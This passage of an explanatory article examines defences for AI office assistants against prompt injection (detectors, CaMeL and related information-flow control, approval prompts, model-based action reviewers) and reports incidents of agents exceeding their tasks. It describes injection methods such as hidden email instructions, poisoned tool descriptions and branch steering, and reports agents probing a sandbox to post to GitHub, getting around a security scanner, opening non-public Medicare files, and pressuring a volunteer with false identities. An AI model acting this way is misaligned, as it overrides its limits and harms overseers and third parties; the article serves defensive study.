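These tests were deliberately hard on the defences. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, used each detector's confidence score to guide the search. An attacker who emails Lina doesn't get that feedback from her assistant, but could open an account with the same product, refine the text there and send her only the version that worked.

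Five of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, a competing defence described below, so they had some interest in showing that training and detectors fail. But they published examples of successful attacks and manually checked that these had not just exploited scoring errors. Their results show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will resist someone who studies it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. The results don't give a success rate for today's products, because newer models may be harder to attack.

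### How scoring changes a detector's results

CASCADE is a detector for MCP that allows text, blocks it or refers it to a person. Its developers audited their own test results in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026). The test contained 3,479 malicious texts and 1,521 harmless ones, none of them adapted to the detector. The same decisions produced very different headline figures, depending on whether a referral counted as a detection.

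| What counts as a detection | Malicious texts detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Referring or blocking | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocking only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

No single way of scoring CASCADE gives both the 94.77% detection rate and the 1.51% false-alarm rate, although a company could advertise them together. CASCADE blocked only 51 of the 5,000 texts and referred 3,424 (68.5%) to a person. It would refer a smaller share in an ordinary mailbox, because most test texts were malicious. But it also referred 155 of the harmless texts, or about 10%. At that rate, if Lina's assistant read 200 harmless texts a day, someone would have to review about 20 of them.

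Adding a language model to review uncertain cases changed neither figure in the first row, even though CASCADE then blocked 1,543 texts instead of 51. The additional blocked texts included 49 harmless ones, and each review took about 2.5 seconds.

About two-thirds of the test texts used one of five fixed templates. The template alone revealed whether a text was malicious, and attackers have no reason to use it. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without a template, the template raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

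Detectors can also stop an assistant from finishing its work. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 32.0% with a detector. The benchmark was partly unfair, because some injected instructions replaced information the assistant needed, such as the contents of a bill it had to pay, and it could not have completed those tasks with any defence.

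### How CaMeL handles an email

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) on the assumption that a model may follow a hidden instruction. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL labels the data that passes between the two models.

Suppose Lina asks, "Find Ana's new email address in my inbox and send her the 2026 contract." The plan might look like this:

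```python
emails = search_inbox("Ana new address")
address = ask_reader("Extract Ana's new address", emails)
contract = read_file("contract_2026.txt")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

1. The planning model receives Lina's request and the tool descriptions, but none of her emails. It generates the four-line program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It searches the inbox and stores the results in `emails`, which the planning model never sees.
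3. A second model reads the emails and returns an address. This reader has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
4. The software labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. `address` came from an email, and only Lina, Ana and the legal team may read `contract`.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks the labels against a policy. Here the policy allows an attachment to go only to people who may read it.

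If one of the emails tells the assistant to forward the salary file, the instruction has no effect on the plan. The reader has no tools, and the program contains no line that opens the salary file.

An attacker could instead send Lina an email that gives Ana's new address as `ana@attacker.example`. The reader might return that address, and the program would then run as planned but with the wrong recipient. The policy stops this attack because the attacker's address doesn't belong to anyone who may read the contract.

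The same policy may block Ana's real new address if the contract's label lists only her old one. Lina would have to confirm the change, which is sensible here but tiresome if it happens several times a day.

### What CaMeL's protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks in its original tests while maintaining "comparable task performance". Later tests found a much greater loss of task performance when the policies were active. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, and then added nine fixed attacks per task.

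| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The last column includes only the attack runs that finished. The completion rates are very uncertain because they come from only 16 different tasks, but the drop from about two-thirds of tasks to 37.5% is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a product.

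Even without policies, separating planning from reading stopped most attacks. In two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not require, so the plan had no call the attacker could exploit. But one task told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the planning model generated a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which let the attacker take control.

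CaMeL reduces task success less with stronger models. In a separate benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, and stronger models do this better. The researchers also had to add the format of each result to the tool descriptions.

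However, a better model won't make a forbidden task allowed. If Lina asks her assistant to pay the amount in a supplier's invoice, the payment has to depend on text that the supplier wrote. A policy that forbids this will block the task.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative called Randori, which lets a plan explicitly accept a particular piece of untrusted data. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user asked the assistant to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Whoever writes the invoice can change what Lina's assistant pays, unless somebody checks the amount and recipient against another source.

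### Less restrictive ways to label data

CaMeL is one form of information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and where it may go. Microsoft researchers developed another, called FIDES. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simple version of information-flow control labels the whole context as untrusted once the assistant reads an outside email, so the assistant can't send anything outside the company for the rest of the task.

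FIDES avoids this by storing the email separately and giving the planning model only its name. A model without tools can read the email and return a limited answer, such as yes or no. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can use that answer to choose the next step.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Compared with a basic planner under the same kind of policy checks, it completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, FIDES let attacks through. Both models date from 2024, and the tests did not use adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

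An agent can also leak private text once it has read it, for instance in a message to another agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by giving the agent a reference number and a short summary instead of the document. A separate program retrieves the document only when it carries out an approved action, and it does not proceed if the agent has changed the recipient since the approval.

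With GPT-4o mini, 0.64% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, compared with 31.48% against an undefended agent. SecureClaw completed 60.8% of harmless tasks, while the undefended agent completed 70.1%. The summary still reveals some information, so a company has to decide what it may contain.

### Attacks that CaMeL doesn't cover

CaMeL controls what the assistant does with untrusted text, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. If Lina asks for a summary of a supplier's email, a hidden instruction can make the model that reads the email leave out a price increase. Lina then makes a bad decision, even though the assistant performed only permitted actions.

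Poisoned tool descriptions are a more serious gap for people who use MCP. CaMeL's planning model reads tool descriptions and treats them as trusted, and FIDES makes the same assumption. A malicious server could therefore influence the plan by putting an instruction in a tool description. Separating planning from reading untrusted data wouldn't prevent this, though policies might still block some of the resulting actions.

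Labels can also miss information that a program reveals by choosing between actions. Suppose a plan sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if Lina's bank balance is low. If her balance is high, `rich` never changes and keeps its "public" label, even though it now reveals that her balance is high. A later line could use it to decide whether to send an email outside the company. Garby and colleagues found this kind of leak in CaMeL, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows a similar one in a simplified model of such a system. An attacker can exploit the leak only if the plan contains suitable steps, and a system that also tracks these choices can prevent it.

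CaMeL also needs changes when agents give instructions to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to summarise job applicants' details and send them to Julie on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address.

Every agent was using CaMeL, without policies. The main agent's plan stayed the same, but the agent included the summary in its instructions to a notification agent. That second agent's planning model treated the hidden instruction as part of a user's request and added the email.

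The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against it, whereas up to 0.5% had succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately. Switching to multi-CaMeL lowered task success in the professional benchmark by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because the planning model has to prepare for pages it can't see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The system's plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and it retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

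An attacker could still exploit steps already in the plan. For example, a plan may include closing any cookie notice that appears. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent's click on it opened a malicious site. They call this branch steering because the attacker selects a path the planner had already allowed.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks a plan before any tool runs. A company could require, for example, that someone approve a contract before the assistant sends it outside the company. If a plan lacks that step, the checker returns an example of how the plan would break the rule, and the planning model tries to fix it. CaMeL still has to check the labels when the plan runs, because the recipient may not be known until then.

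### Simpler restrictions

Few companies can rebuild their assistants around labels, but the rest can still limit which tools an assistant uses together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta in one session. It broadens private data to include sensitive systems, and outside communication to include any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file.

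Lina could apply the rule to her mailbox in several ways. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or it could read everything but send new messages only to trusted recipients. It could also draft messages for her to approve. Limiting the assistant to trusted senders is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because an attacker may take over a colleague's account or get the colleague to forward a harmful document.

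A network allowlist limits an assistant to approved sites. This stops it from sending data directly to an attacker's server, but approved sites can pass the data on, as Bing did in the SearchLeak attack. Meta suggests a related limit for a travel assistant, which could open only web addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones it constructed itself. This would stop the assistant from leaking private data, such as a salary, by adding it to the end of an address. It would also block some legitimate searches, since many websites put the search terms in the address.

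Separate sessions prevent an instruction on a web page from reaching a conversation that contains private files. They protect less if the sessions share memory or if the user copies a long summary from one to the other.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control | Actions and transfers that a policy forbids, based on the data's labels | Someone has to label data and write policies, and some tasks become impossible |
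| Rule of Two | Untrusted text, private data and outside actions coming together without supervision | Tasks that need all three can't run unattended |
| Network allowlist | Direct connections to unapproved sites | The assistant can't browse freely, and someone has to maintain the list |
| Separate sessions | Instructions in one context reaching data in another | The user or software has to transfer useful information between sessions |

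Lina could combine some of these restrictions when she compares a supplier's published price with her contract. One session, with no access to her files, would read the supplier's website and return only a number. A second session, with no web access, would open the contract and compare the prices. A hidden instruction on the website could make the first session return the wrong price, but it couldn't make the second session open the salary file, because that session receives only a number from the first.

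## Do approval requests keep people in control?

A company can forbid its assistant to email strangers, but a fixed rule that keeps a contract from a thief would also stop Lina from using the assistant to send it to a new lawyer. Assistants often handle such cases with an approval request. This works only if she reads the request and it contains enough information for her to decide.

### What the user needs to see

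Suppose Lina has asked her assistant to email the 2026 contract to Ana. Before sending it, the software shows a prompt: "Allow the mail plugin to use send_file?" She clicks "Allow" because she did ask for a file to be sent. But she would see the same prompt if a hidden instruction had replaced Ana's address with an attacker's, or if the model had attached the salary file. The prompt doesn't show the recipient or the file, so she can't tell these cases apart even if she reads it carefully.

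She needs to know who asked for the action, what data it uses, where the data will go and whether she can undo it.

| What Lina needs to know | Vague request | Informative request |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | "The mail plugin wants to send a file" | You asked for this at 10:42, but the address came from an outside email |
| What data it uses | Not shown | `contract_2026.txt`, from the Legal folder |
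| Where the data goes | Not shown | `ana@attacker.example`, outside the company; you have never written to this address |
| Whether she can undo it | Not shown | No, you can't recall the email |

Ordinary software should fill in the details in an approval request from the tool call. If the model wrote the summary, a hidden instruction that led it to make the call could also make the summary reassuring.

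The first row is the hardest to fill in. The software has the file name and the address, but most assistants don't record which text led the model to choose that address. A system such as CaMeL could supply that information because it labels each value with its source, but an MCP server that asks the user a question couldn't, because it receives only the call.

Sometimes the model also decides whether to ask for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a written policy that its models follow when operating a computer, which covers the actions that need the user's confirmation. If the model mistakes a risky action for a routine one, the user may never get a request.

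### What people do with frequent requests

In 2012, Android showed users an app's permissions before they installed it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation, and 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Those users saw one list per app, whereas a coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon.

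Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

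Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

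The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so nothing of their own was at risk. An engineer might look harder at a command that could delete her own company's database. Still, most testers approved the dangerous command shown on their screens, even early on. Showing fewer requests, or more detailed ones, may help, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that to be enough.

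Many people also turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One configuration file always let Codex start another copy of itself with the safety checks off.

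### How a second model reviews actions

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer systems in which a separate model call approves or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI released its system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026 and included it in ChatGPT Work in July. Anthropic made its system, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that most Claude apps on those plans would follow.

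Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the current project need no review. A programmer can inspect those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
2. For most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, the reviewing model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
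3. If the quick check flags an action, the reviewer considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. This second decision is final.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Auto-review relies more on the sandbox. Codex can act freely inside it, and the reviewer examines only requests to go outside it, such as using a blocked network connection. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of those seven and stops to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

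According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a call to an app or MCP tool goes to the reviewer if the tool's annotations or approval settings require approval. Annotations are labels that the tool's developer supplies, so a tool that deletes files but is labeled "read-only" might escape review.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
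| What the system withholds from it | The agent's own messages and all tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, which keeps most hidden instructions away from the reviewer. A separate detector scans those results before the agent reads them.

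But a reviewer that sees only the user's request and the proposed call can't check where a detail came from. If Lina's assistant tries to email the contract to `ana@attacker.example`, the reviewer can't tell whether the address came from her contacts or from a hostile email. If it blocks such calls to be safe, it may also block emails to Ana's real address, as CaMeL's policy can. OpenAI's reviewer could look up the source in the tool results, but a hidden instruction in those results could also reach the reviewer.

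### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one. Both companies have published figures for their own systems.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
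| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | 0.9% denied |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections aimed at running code or sending data out | 0.7% missed |

These results don't show which reviewer is better, because the companies used different cases. The 0.9% isn't strictly an error rate, since tired users may have approved some actions they should have denied. For prompt injections, Auto-review's miss rate rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

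The 17% comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Lina could have the same problem if she asked her assistant to "tidy the contracts folder" and it deleted the old contracts.

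An outside test found many more misses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous. The testers chose hard cases, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. But many risky actions never reached the reviewer because the agent carried them out by editing project files. Version control can restore those files, but it can't undo what a live system did after reading them.

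Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the added context reduced the share of artificial attacks the reviewer missed from 12% to 7%.

### How much does a 100% block rate prove?

The Decoder reported that when ChatGPT Work launched, OpenAI claimed Auto-review had blocked 100% of attempts to extract protected data during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. i-SCOOP adds that the attempts included attack patterns the reviewing model hadn't seen in training, and that nobody had independently verified the result. Neither outlet gives the number of attempts or describes the attacks in more detail. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), makes the weaker claim that Auto-review helps prevent unauthorised sharing.

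The number of attempts matters a great deal, as it did for the 949 attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate *p* is the value at which the chance of that result, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A reviewer that misses one attack in 100 could therefore still get a perfect score in 300 trials. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the testers never tried sending data through a link preview, even 3,000 blocked attempts would be little evidence that the reviewer would catch that attack.

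Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs and reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.4% for each model. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeating a scenario always gives the same result, there were only 72 independent trials, and the bound is 4.1%.

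The test also shows little about how well the reviewer catches attacks, because even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average.

In Codex, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. A rival of OpenAI commissioned the test, which covered Codex rather than ChatGPT Work and used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The results don't disprove the 100% claim, but they show that attacks could succeed with Auto-review on. Trębacz and colleagues had also warned in April that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands. Simon Willison's main question about ChatGPT Work in August was how it defends against prompt injection, which he said OpenAI had not explained, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

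### Is a model a better judge than a tired person?

Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had seen. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 937 commands (89%), and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943, only six more, so a tired person adds very little protection for routine commands.

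Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work they do in each.

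Fewer interruptions also make long tasks practical. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Both companies benefit commercially when agents run longer, so more independent tests would be useful.

The main objection is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 2% of tasks and its reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. Harm occurs in 0.2% of tasks if the errors are independent, but in the full 2% if whatever misleads the agent always misleads the reviewer too. The real rate is probably in between, and testing the reviewer on a separate list of attacks won't measure it. A company could reduce the overlap by using a different developer's model as the reviewer, or by showing the reviewer different information, as Anthropic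 does, though both models could still misread an ambiguous request.

People also lose track of what an agent is doing when it works for hours without asking them anything, and they may have only the finished result to judge. If they approved each step, they would at least have a chance to notice that the agent had misunderstood the job, though less of one if they clicked "Allow" without reading. Asking them to approve a plan at the start is probably a better way to keep them informed, since the plan describes the whole job and users reject plans fairly often.

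### What to ask about, what to forbid and what to make reversible

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Following this literally would bring back the flood of requests, because an assistant uses a credential every time it searches Lina's drive. The list is more useful if an employer first removes the actions that can be forbidden or made reversible.

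Some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside address, are almost never part of legitimate work. Asking Lina to approve them mostly gives an attacker another chance to catch her when she is tired. Auto mode has "hard denies", which are designed to block such actions even if the user requests them. To proceed, Lina would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The reviewer can only block an action it recognises, so withholding the permission at the connected service is safer where possible.

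The assistant can usually take reversible actions without asking for approval. If the drive keeps earlier versions, Lina can restore a document that the assistant has edited badly. Deletion becomes reversible if the assistant can only move files to a recycle bin that it can't empty. An email can wait in the outbox for ten minutes, though this helps only if Lina checks the outbox before it is sent. These measures don't work once information has left the company. Lina can cancel a shared link, but a stranger may already have read the file.

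That leaves actions that are sometimes legitimate, hard to undo and dependent on something Lina knows.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a document with version history | Allow, then let Lina review it | She can restore the earlier version |
| Delete a contract | Move it to a recycle bin | A mistake costs her a few minutes |
| Send a contract to a new outside address | Ask Lina | She may know whether the address is Ana's |
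| Pay a supplier at a new bank account | Ask someone who checks with the supplier by phone | The invoice itself may be false |
| Give the assistant wider permissions | Leave to an administrator, outside the conversation | The agent shouldn't control its own limits |
| Send passwords or access tokens outside | Forbid | Legitimate tasks almost never need it |

The phone call about a new bank account helps only if the caller gets the supplier's number from somewhere other than the invoice.

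## What if the agent exceeds its task without an attacker?

An agent can open files it should not, even if nobody has hidden an instruction in what it reads. OpenAI lists unauthorised action by a model as a separate risk from misuse by people, both during its own development work and after release.

### Misunderstanding, persistence and disregard

Suppose Lina asks her agent for a spreadsheet of the renewal dates in her company's supplier contracts. The agent could do more than she asked in several ways.

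| | What the agent does | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | It finds two folders called "Contracts" and reads the one with employment contracts | A question to Lina, or a more exact request |
| Excessive persistence | It can't open one locked contract, so it searches shared folders and old emails until it finds a copy | An instruction to leave the date blank if a file won't open |
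| Deliberate disregard | Lina has told it to use only the supplier folder. The model's reasoning notes that a copy elsewhere is off limits, and the agent opens it anyway | A permission that covers only the supplier folder |

"Deliberate" is used loosely here to mean that the agent crosses a limit mentioned in the model's recorded reasoning, whether or not it has intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found examples when it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model's reasoning sometimes noted that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

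The drive's log would look much the same in all three rows, because each time the agent opens a file that Lina's account is allowed to read. Long tasks make the cause even harder to identify. OpenAI has found that its models get worse at retaining instructions over long runs, so an agent may cross a limit simply because the instruction no longer affects it after six hours of other text.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, used to list misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi points out that the November 2026 revision combines them, and says he would have kept them separate. It makes little difference to Lina's colleagues why the agent read their employment contracts, but the cause matters for prevention, because a clearer request prevents a misunderstanding but doesn't stop an agent that ignores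 clear requests.

### The OpenAI model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had put the model into limited use, only internally.

In one internal test, the agent worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit through GitHub. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access. The agent spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its results.

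The conflicting instructions could explain why the agent tried GitHub, but not why it spent an hour on the sandbox, where earlier models had given up. In another task, a security scanner blocked the agent's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The agent then got around the scanner and stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so, which is much closer to deliberate disregard.

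OpenAI credits monitoring for the discovery, but doesn't say whether a person or a program first noticed the GitHub post. Staff closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The reviewers described earlier judge one action at a time, so they can miss a series of individually acceptable steps that add up to something the user would have refused.

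When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. OpenAI gives no numbers and rates every missed action as low in severity. One missed command timed out, but would otherwise have stopped every program the agent had permission to stop. A user with unsaved work might have rated it as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

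### The agent that opened Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the incident as part of an internal capability evaluation, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes it as part of training. Either way, no customer was using the agent, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

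OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. That task covered published statistics, but only Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, could have authorised access to its internal files. When the website refused a request for some data, the agent found a way around the refusal. This is at least excessive persistence. It may also have been deliberate disregard, but that depends on the model's reasoning, which OpenAI didn't describe in its notification to the agency.

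Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes that notification. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information.

Nobody noticed the intrusion until August, when OpenAI found it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

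Officials said the agent's contact with three other government websites involved authorised access to public data, according to BOL News. But Information Age reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which TechRadar names as one of the three. Failed attempts also matter because they can show that an agent has begun to look for a way round a limit.

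Services Australia strengthened the website's security, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. OpenAI has since stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company presents this as a response to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. An office assistant that has to look up suppliers' prices can't work under the same restriction.

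### The 122 test runs at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test of seven models in July 2026. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data, inside a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before.

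In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, but the volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

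| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI also attributes most of the actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

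AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI wasn't monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI is now adding live monitoring of tests and tighter network controls, and researchers will have to justify internet access each time.

In a number of runs, the agent went too far partly because a faulty prompt led it to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. In some other runs, agents went too far even though they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell when the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, calls this uncertain even for the most serious case. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* confirms that the agents never broke out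 of their sandbox. They used access that AISI had given them for another purpose.

### How much this applies to office assistants

None of the three cases involved a customer's office assistant. Two involved internal models or agents without the usual public safeguards, and AISI had switched off filters on models it was testing for their ability to attack computers. Lina's assistant has a different job, fewer ways to reach the internet and, in many products, a reviewer that checks risky actions, so the rates from AISI's test can't predict how often her assistant will exceed its task.

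The cases do show that an agent can cross a limit without an attacker, and that people may not notice for weeks. The OpenAI and Medicare agents went too far after meeting an obstacle. Such obstacles are common in offices, where files are locked and logins expire. The 52 real overreaches on which Anthropic tested auto mode are more relevant to everyday use. They don't give a rate either, because Anthropic selected them for being overreaches.

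Even tests designed to measure overreach give conflicting results about which model is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond the authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. AISI measured how often the models completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others use.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
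|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and some of the behaviour may have occurred because the model detected that it was in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra may also be better at finishing an attack once it has started one. Still, some of AISI's tests explicitly prohibited anything not listed as in scope, and the attacks continued. OpenAI built its test around the Hugging Face incident, so the 0% is good evidence that OpenAI has reduced that kind of failure, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

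### Named tools and general computer access

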